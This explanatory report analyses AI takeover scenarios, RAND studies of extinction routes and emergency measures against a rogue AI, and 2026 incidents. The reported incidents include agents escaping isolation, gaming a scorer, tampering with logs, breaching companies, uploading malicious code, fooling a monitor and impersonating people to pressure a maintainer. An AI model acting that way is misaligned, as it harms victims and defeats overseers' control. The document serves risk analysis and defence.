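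Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and allies with DeepCent's AI, as Finnveden would expect. It then offers its services to dozens of governments, and more than a dozen accept. The two misaligned AIs gain control of conventional weapons and prepare biological ones, but they still estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. Waiting would lower that chance, because America has far more computing power and is using it to improve Elara-3. After failing to provoke a world war, they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe, with the last quarter going to America and its allies.

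Elara-3 accepts the deal, although its side would probably win a war, because it hates the death and destruction a war would cause. The misaligned AIs take advantage of this. Better protection against disease might have made their threat less frightening and won humanity a better deal. The story also depends on earlier investment in ways to enforce the treaty, under which governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and inspect the rest.

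The trustworthy rival makes an enormous difference in the story, as both Buterin and Kokotajlo would predict. But the story is not independent evidence that such a rival is likely. Its author says Elara-3 turns out well partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group. Kokotajlo finds the ending a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he takes it seriously because similar things often happen in the group's role-playing exercises.

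Writing a scenario can show that a series of events fits together or reveal a gap in a plan, which is why Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to say who would build the defensive AIs, because nobody could do so before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining them. Asking who would build them is a fair test of Buterin's proposal, and more useful than asking whether air filters work.

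A scenario can't establish how likely its ending is. A story that needs ten events, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only about an 11% chance of coming true. The chance of takeover could still be much higher, because many other stories could end the same way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote AI 2027 after about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from over 100 people, which probably helped them remove implausible events. They still call accurate prediction an impossible task, and compare guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

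Buterin's reply has the same limit. He gives good reasons to doubt that an engineered disease would quietly kill almost everyone, but a superintelligence might choose another method. Demski expects it to have a better plan than any that people can think of. We can expect to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves will beat us, but only because we have seen grandmasters win. We have no similar evidence about how a superintelligence would fare against a prepared society.

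### How events compare with the scenario so far

People can at least check the scenario's early predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable AI progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July, and an August update from the AI Futures Project gave a range of roughly 70% to 90%. At 75%, it would be mid-2027 before an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than give up AI for coding. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The year 2027 was never the group's median forecast for human-level general AI, though they considered it the single most likely year when they published the scenario.

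By November 2026, Kokotajlo expected AI to begin rapidly improving itself in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The most influential new evidence was a report by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. It found that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. But Anthropic removed the most important data before publication, so outsiders can't check the result. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50% and warns against expecting superintelligence that year.

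Faster progress hurts Buterin's plan because people would have less time to install defenses. But it doesn't show that the leading AI will be misaligned or that its rivals will disappear. Events so far look better for him on the question of rivals. Several companies were competing closely for the lead at the start of 2026, which is partly why the AI Futures Project wrote its second scenario. The expected merger of China's AI projects also doesn't seem to have happened by August.

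Buterin has since promoted what he calls "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). Kokotajlo's group has put more effort into gaining time. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) presents, as a recommendation rather than a forecast, a scenario in which American and Chinese government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Buterin also wants to slow down, and said in 2025 that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three.

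The August update also gives some reason to doubt Buterin's second condition, that the AI can't hack everyone's defences. In the original scenario, OpenBrain was secure against major criminal hackers by mid-2026. The AI Futures Project now doubts that the real companies have reached that level, because Anthropic and OpenAI aren't yet secure against current AI agents.

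## RAND's scenario studies and crisis exercises

*AI 2027* describes one way an AI might kill nearly everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND examined whether and how an AI could kill every human in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. RAND researchers have also studied what a government could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, and have had officials and analysts act out such a crisis.

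### Whether an AI could kill everyone

Vermeer, who also worked on RAND's safeguards based on physical limits, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute this, so they tried to construct one involving nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or changes to the climate. They set aside whether an AI would try and asked only whether it could succeed. A catastrophe that left a few thousand survivors didn't count as extinction, because they could eventually revive the species.

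RAND's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Even if an AI launched them all, the team expects that some people would survive the blasts, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The AI would also need a way to launch them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length but mistakes RAND's desk study for a war game, lists three possibilities. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, the AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might seize control through computer networks.

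The RAND team was less reassuring about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably be almost 100 per cent lethal. If one person in ten thousand avoided infection, about 800,000 people would remain however deadly the diseases were, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk and didn't rule it out.

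The climate case came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Carbon dioxide alone wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, though they weren't sure what an AI would contribute to it. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide both the factories and the warming.

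Vermeer concludes that each of these plans would be "immensely challenging to carry out" and that none could happen by accident. He also thinks it plausible that someone could, perhaps unintentionally, build an AI able to overcome the obstacles.

### What the AI would need

The team identified four things an AI would need and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail. The first column below lists them, and the other columns give a judgement on whether hardening could interfere with each one and whether an AI would also need it to take power without killing everyone.

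| Needed for extinction | Could hardening get in the way? | Needed for a takeover? |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of causing extinction | No, because hardening doesn't change the AI | No, wanting power is enough |
| Control of key physical systems | Yes, with patched control software and manual shutdowns | Yes, or influence over the people who run them |
| The ability to persuade people and avoid detection | Partly, with approval by several people and routine monitoring | Yes, until resistance no longer matters |
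| The ability to keep running without human maintainers | Very little, though limits on robots might delay it | No, the AI could keep people working for it |

Hardening could therefore strengthen two of the four obstacles. If an AI needed a chemical company to build a plant for one of the heat-trapping gases, inspectors who measure the air near factories could detect the gas even if the company falsified its paperwork. Early warning of a disease gives remote towns more time to close their roads before the first infected visitor arrives. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance, fewer nuclear weapons and restrictions on heat-trapping chemicals as a "surefire way" to lessen extinction risk from AI or anything else. That seems too strong for surveillance, which only warns people, whereas dismantling a warhead keeps every attacker from using it.

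AI may come to depend less on human maintainers even if no one tries to bring that about. In Asterisk's debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant wouldn't be surprised if AI had the mental abilities to look after itself within ten years, but expected it to have too few robot bodies. Another replied that if manufacturers already make 10,000 a year and production is growing, an AI that clever might have many bodies to use. Robots can also make people more dependent on machines. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over repair work, there may be too few trained people to restore services after an attack. A city could prepare by keeping some crews who can repair water pumps without robots.

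### Two objections to the extinction study

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND report, argues that loss of control would come first and make extinction easy. An AI that ruled humanity could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. Past genocides required only simple technology. The AI would also not need to hurry, because it could have billions of years to finish.

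This is a serious objection to treating the study as reassurance about takeover. In the study, the main obstacle to extinction by disease was that people would isolate themselves, but an isolated island can't hold out for centuries against an AI that controls every port and factory. Detection also stops helping once nobody can act on it. An extinction study would count 800,000 people surviving under an AI's permanent control as a success for humanity, even though humanity would have lost what hardening was supposed to protect.

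The objection is much weaker against the team's findings about an AI that attacks before it has power. It also assumes that the AI has already conquered the population. People most need to know how easily an AI could do that, and we can't infer it from how easily the AI could kill people afterward. The RAND team didn't set out to answer that question either.

Another objection is that a superintelligence might not use any of the three technologies. Failing to find a nuclear route to extinction gives almost no information about weapons nobody has invented. But an additional method could only make extinction easier, so this objection weakens the impression that the obstacles are large, not the conclusion that extinction is possible. The nuclear finding holds up best because it depends on the number of warheads and the area of farmland, which greater intelligence doesn't change unless the AI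 gets more warheads built.

The report acknowledges part of this problem. It says that a capable attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on the places that a disease had spared. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Examining the three threats separately could therefore understate their combined danger.

### Emergency measures against an AI that has spread

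In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort responses if prevention fails and a rogue AI is running on computers around the world: an electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and specialised AI tools. He chose them because they might have worldwide reach and the United States might be able to carry them out alone at short notice. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI.

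The first response is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send an electromagnetic pulse to the ground and might destroy the electronics on which the AI runs. Vermeer finds that this would be worth doing only if four assumptions held:

- The pulse would damage the right equipment. A metal-clad building without windows can reduce the field inside it tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection.
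- The United States would have enough suitable weapons. One explosion produces a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.
- The pulse would hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to fight back.
- Other nuclear powers wouldn't mistake it for the start of a war and retaliate.

Nobody could properly check the first assumption without setting off a real pulse. The third is just as worrying, because if the AI had shielded robots or copies of itself in storage, the pulse might cut power to hospitals and still leave the AI able to recover first.

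Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but it would be very difficult. One way is to disrupt the directory that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine are based in the United States. But many networks keep their own copies of the directory, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another way is to stop the largest network companies from directing traffic, but many of them are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find routes through smaller networks. Physically disconnecting cables would be slower still, because networks meet at over 1,500 exchange points and also connect through satellites and private links.

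Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are relatively more likely to work, though nobody has built them. One kind, which his RAND colleague Edward Geist calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt for the rogue AI and delete it. The hunter might have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from scattered machines. But to beat an independent opponent, the hunter might have to be too independent for people to control. An emergency off switch would help people stop the hunter afterwards, but the rogue AI might discover the switch and use it.

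He suggests combining the three responses, starting with the AI tools, then restricting the internet and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because a hunter that spreads over the internet can't reach new machines once the internet is off, and the data centres that run it might not survive the pulse.

His study also shows that some hardening could protect the attacker. The internet's many alternative routes, built to keep it working when cables break, would also keep a rogue AI connected. Shielding a data centre against an electromagnetic pulse protects whatever is running there, and backups of a cloud company's systems might contain copies of the AI. By contrast, a hospital's offline records and a town's manual water controls help people without giving the AI anywhere to run. Preparations for a rogue AI should therefore focus more on helping people run services without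 the network than on making every network harder to switch off. Making networks more resilient may still be worthwhile as protection against storms and ordinary criminals.

The finding that no option is reliable applies mainly to a government acting alone and without plans. If governments and companies had prepared together, they could try local and regional measures that Vermeer left out. For example, officials and data-centre operators could agree beforehand on who may order a power cut, how to verify the order and which hospitals need other computers first. Countries could also agree on how to warn one another. These measures would not guarantee success against a superintelligence, but they could replace a worldwide pulse with much less destructive options.

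The study is also a strong argument for preventing a global loss of control, because without a reliable emergency response, nobody should count on fixing one after it happens. Vermeer mentions alignment research, AI systems that restrain other AI, and stopping AI development, but doesn't compare them. In Scientific American he opposes a complete stop because people value the benefits of AI, though the study doesn't settle whether development should stop.

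### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has also tested how people might make decisions in such a crisis. Its "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises are two-hour role-playing sessions about crises involving advanced AI. RAND's Rich Girven, who describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction, says the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by autumn 2025, with more than 1,400 player hours. That is about 13 players per session.

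The exercise closest to a takeover scenario is Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025. The players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, and in one run nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

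In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

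In the first turn, the players struggled most with deciding whom to blame. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, perhaps around Taiwan. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. They didn't think the United States could do both. A week of uncertainty could do great harm. If the number of infected machines doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after a week.

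Players looked for "no-regret" responses that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening cyberdefences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. This use of the term is looser than either sense defined earlier, because a response can suit every attacker and still do more harm than it prevents. Isolating a data centre might cut a hospital off from its records when the attacker was never there. The players also used the term in the middle of an attack, so they weren't considering futures in which no attack occurs.

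In the second turn, players in every run expected the damage to critical infrastructure to be so severe that they would need backups to restore it. They mentioned finance, food and health care. Players in one run realised that they might also need a separate communications system, because the AI had probably compromised the telephone networks. Restoring from backups also requires trustworthy communications, because an engineer with a clean copy of a power station's software still needs to find out when it's safe to install it.

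The players also lacked a list of the most vulnerable infrastructure, and they doubted that the government could shut down the right robots and control systems without shutting down everything. Private companies own most of the relevant equipment and information, and some manufacturers are abroad. Some players wanted physical off switches because an AI might disable a software switch. In the two runs where players discussed how to introduce physical switches, they raised concerns about security and civil rights.

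Every group wanted to attack the rogue AI, but none knew how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, though Vermeer's later study gives good reason to doubt that such weapons would work. Many players thought an effective response might be almost impossible once the AI had spread that far, so they emphasised building defences and writing a plan beforehand.

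### What the exercises found about biosurveillance

Viral Uplift is a larger set of exercises about people misusing AI to create biological threats. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability to develop.

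This is useful support for biosurveillance against human misuse and accidents. It is weaker evidence about how high a priority biosurveillance should be overall, because people facing a pandemic will want to have detected it sooner. Players facing the cyberattack in Robot Insurgency asked instead for backups and rapid analysis of AI systems. Viral Uplift also doesn't test whether surveillance would detect a virus that a superintelligence had designed to evade it.

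The participants also disagreed about whether AI merely makes existing biological threats worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Surveillance can't resolve either question, but a warning from sewage testing would help whatever the answers are, which may be part of surveillance's appeal.

### What role-play can and can't show

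Role-play is a good way to find missing capacities. A government may have one plan for a cyberattack and another for a crisis with China, and notice that they conflict only when it has to use both in the same meeting. Or an official may ask for a list of vulnerable power stations and find that none exists, which is useful to know even if the scenario never happens.

A crisis exercise can also show which beliefs drive a decision. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have built AGI. The players' advice depended on whether they believed the technical claims and how much time they thought they had. Those who expected the first country with AGI to gain a decisive lead favoured more aggressive action, which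 would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Better ways to verify such claims might prevent a hasty decision in a real crisis.

But two hours of discussion can't determine which defences are worth buying, because players can ask for backups, off switches and secure communications without paying for them or choosing between them. Agreement across several runs is also weaker evidence when every group hears the same story. If all four groups hear at the start that a rogue AI has compromised the country's infrastructure, it's not surprising that they all want backups.

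The exercises provide even less evidence about whether a defence would hold against a superintelligence. In Robot Insurgency, RAND's researchers scripted the AI's actions beforehand, so it couldn't look for weaknesses in the players' plans. A skilled person playing the AI could respond to the players, but only with strategies a human can think of.

Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might be able to identify the attacker quickly or start with better-protected infrastructure. Comparing these with the first four runs could show whether such improvements help officials make faster or more consistent decisions. The comparison couldn't show how well the infrastructure would withstand the AI, because the scenario's writers would have to decide that themselves.

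## What tests and incidents with current AI show

In RAND's exercises, the people who wrote the scenario decided what the AI could do. Tests can measure what AI can do, but only for models that already exist. Since January 2026, AI agents have also attacked real organisations without permission, so we can see how some ordinary defences performed.

### Attacks on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The AI agent being tested starts with access to one part of the network and has to plan and carry out the rest of the attack by itself.

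Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came next, finishing in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, gives higher figures of 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

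With only ten attempts, a model that finishes six might have a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 80%, so the gap between the two models could be luck. The improvement over time is less likely to be luck, because newer models keep getting further. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were completing nearly the whole attack.

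But the network had no security staff or defensive software, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. AISI plans to add active defences, but its simulations still had none in July.

An agent with a 0.6 chance of success per attempt and no penalty for failure would have a 0.94 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. The simulation can't show how much a competent hospital security team would lower that figure, but it does suggest that hospitals should no longer count on intruders getting lost inside their networks.

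AISI also measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means the length grows nearly sixfold each year instead of less than threefold. When AI improves faster, any given defence delays it for less time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't say whether they mark a new, faster trend, partly because its test is almost too easy for them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on its computing.

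### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several leading models to search a test copy of their research platform for faulty settings. They found and fixed several real problems.

This was an easy case for repair because the people who found the problems also ran the system. Most software has thousands of users who don't know the person who found the flaw. OpenAI's figure of nearly a thousand Linux flaws counts discoveries and drafted patches, not repaired computers. To know whether AI is making software safer overall, we would need to know what share of flaws users have fixed and how long it took them. In a hypothetical case where AI finds 1,000 flaws and people repair 400 of them within three months, 600 remain for an attacker with a similar AI to find.

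Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, judges that attackers now have the advantage and may keep it for some time, though he acknowledges some progress in using AI to secure software. His judgement is plausible because an attacker can use a flaw as soon as an AI finds it, while a defender has to wait for other people to install the patch.

Defenders get a head start against most criminals because the companies with the best models restrict who can use them for hacking. The head start shrinks as open-weight models improve, because anyone can download and run these models, and their makers can't monitor them or take them back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts their lag behind the best models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI adds that open-weight models may not match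 the latest jump in ability as quickly.

A company that installs patches within a month can benefit from this head start, but one that takes six months may still be exposed when criminals can download a model able to find the same flaw, especially since the software's maker first has to write the patch. Cost is unlikely to deter the criminals. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model AISI tested.

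None of this head start remains if the best AI is itself the attacker.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Backups and patches do nothing against an engineered disease. One of the main obstacles to making one has been the difficulty of laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of how much AI lowers this obstacle, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. All could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025 with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks resembling the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

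AI made no clear difference to the main result. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

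AI showed some benefit on less demanding measures. In the AI group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% in the other group, and people with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly reduced people's chances or more than doubled them.

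Participants found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show someone how to handle equipment. The models also often gave wrong answers on the DNA design task. Later models may be more helpful and make fewer mistakes, and the researchers warn against treating the trial as a worst case for newer AI.

The trial also gave every participant a laboratory and materials, so it did not test how well DNA screening would stop someone who had to order those materials. If AI makes laboratory work easier, screening will matter more, because fewer attackers will fail after they get the materials.

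The trial is weak evidence in either direction about a takeover attempt. Instead of relying on novices, a misaligned AI could pay an experienced laboratory that didn't know what it was making, or wait until robots could do the work.

### How early an unknown disease comes to light

If someone did release a new virus, it would matter how soon anybody noticed. Sewage testing has a good record of detecting diseases that laboratories already look for. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London sewage collected from February onwards, and health authorities offered children in the city an extra vaccine dose although nobody there had become paralysed.

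In New York State the same year, scientists found poliovirus in sewage only after a man developed polio. The stored samples dated from before he fell ill, but laboratories had collected them to track COVID-19 and hadn't tested them for polio.

No laboratory has a specific test for an unknown pathogen, so every city starts in New York's position. COVID-19 was discovered when doctors in Wuhan noticed patients with unexplained pneumonia in December 2019. The virus had probably been spreading for weeks by then. Laboratories identified it from those patients' samples.

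Sequencing all the genetic material in sewage might shorten this delay, but so far it doesn't seem to have revealed a new human epidemic before doctors did. Estimates of how many days it would save against an unknown virus therefore rest mostly on calculation. This is a reason to run more trials, since even a few days would help against a natural pandemic. But it would be rash to assume that today's systems could catch a virus designed to spread silently.

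### Persuading people who could refuse

The last step in many defences is a person who can refuse, such as an engineer who must approve a restart or a laboratory worker who checks an order. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared how well AI and skilled humans persuade people, using four experiments that included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

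In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people on average, compared with a neutral chat, and how many points further AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
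| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did paid research beforehand and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but the AI still beat them by about 4 points.

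In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to out-persuade people mainly by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An organisation could therefore require short requests and a waiting period before anyone approves something dangerous. That would remove the AI's advantage over the best human persuaders, but the AI would still be about as persuasive as an elite debater.

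Relying on approvers to notice lies looks much less promising. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. An approver should therefore check important claims independently, for example by phoning the control room, instead of judging how convincing the message is.

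When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a slow campaign to change public opinion, although an AI could keep talking to people. The fading offers very little protection when an AI needs an approver to be wrong for only a minute.

These figures don't measure how likely an approver is to give in. The participants had no duty to refuse, and changing their minds cost them at most a pound. A power-station engineer has training and colleagues, and could lose their job. The participants had also agreed to a conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, whereas an attacker might not get even one reply. But the experiments do undermine the idea that nothing could be more persuasive than skilled, motivated humans. Requiring several approvers still helps if they judge independently, but an AI can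 hold a separate conversation with each of them at the same time.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

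OpenAI had placed about 1,200 agents in separate test environments, but they communicated through a message board that nobody had authorised. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). They then spent days trying to get the cheats past the automatic scorer, sometimes by tampering with logs. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked.

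Isolation failed as a defence. The agents were supposed to have no contact with one another or with outside systems, but they managed both. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reported that they got out through a previously unknown software flaw. Prompt patching couldn't have prevented this, because no patch existed.

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. An AI's developer therefore won't always be the first to know if it goes rogue. Investigators need records that the agents can't change, so a log copied to a separate system may be as useful after a breach as a backup of the data.

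The agents weren't trying to take over anything, but their behaviour supports part of Karnofsky's worry about large numbers of copies. Hundreds of them worked together even though their operators had tried to keep them apart. A defence that assumes each copy will act alone is therefore unsafe even against current AI. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and says it might be the last we get.

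### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

In all four cases the test instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four. This failure was more ordinary than the one at OpenAI, because the models didn't have to find a way out. Monitoring also failed at two of the first three victim organisations, which hadn't noticed the intrusion, according to State of AI.

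The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. It tried to set up an email account to register with the library, but couldn't pay for the phone number it needed. It looked for another way to register and eventually found one. This is a small example of Yudkowsky and Soares's point that an AI will go round an obstacle. The registration checks still slowed the AI down and made it do more things that someone could have noticed.

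Fifteen computers installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a security company's database. Checking new software before installing it would have protected them. If each computer's login details had given access only to what that computer needed, the intrusion might not have spread further.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target of its exercise because they had similar names. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A company in this position could restore the records from a good offline backup, but it couldn't undo the download.

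A third model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped attacking when it realised its mistake. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on attacking.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning referred to the real internet as a simulation. After further tests, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5's reasoning also fooled one of the new monitors that Anthropic later tried on it, which accepted the model's own account that no real harm was happening. Anthropic says its new monitors that block actions as they happen catch such behaviour reliably. METR is investigating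 the incidents independently, which is important because Anthropic is assessing its own products.

### The maintainer who refused

AISI, which tests other organisations' AI, had an incident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise and switched off the developers' safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 test runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about one in five) included such actions, but the runs weren't fully independent because some agents reused accounts that others had left behind.

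In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It posed as several invented people to press a volunteer maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and someone else who was suspicious of the code opened it only on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer's refusal is encouraging after the persuasion experiments. The maintainer had a clear job, could examine the code, and could take as long as necessary. The agent also invented supporters, and an AI could use the same tactic to get around a rule that several people must approve a change. If the approvers are online accounts, the AI may be able to create them, so they need to be people the others have met.

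One refusal is weak evidence about how often maintainers would refuse. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier. If each maintainer had a 95% chance of refusing and an AI approached 50 of them separately, the chance that at least one would accept would be about 92%.

AISI's own defences had mixed results. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving the network, and staff stopped every run within an hour. But the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The agents didn't try to break out of their test environment into AISI's other systems, so the incident didn't test whether the environment would have contained them.

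### What carries over to stronger AI

The tests closely resemble real human misuse. A criminal with a downloaded model is using a slightly older version of what AISI tested, against hospitals that may be no better defended than AISI's simulation. The incidents are also direct evidence about a rogue AI of limited ability. The agents pursued goals or used means that nobody had approved, and ordinary measures such as code review and monitoring sometimes stopped them. But they were all trying to finish a test, and an AI trying to survive or gain power might hide much more carefully.

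We learn more about superintelligence from defenses that fail against current AI than from defenses that hold. If a misconfigured connection lets out today's AI, it would certainly let out a stronger one. But a maintainer who refuses Mythos 5 might not refuse an AI that had spent months becoming a trusted colleague, so a defense that works now may fail against the next model. People need to fix the failures already found, whatever they think about superintelligence.

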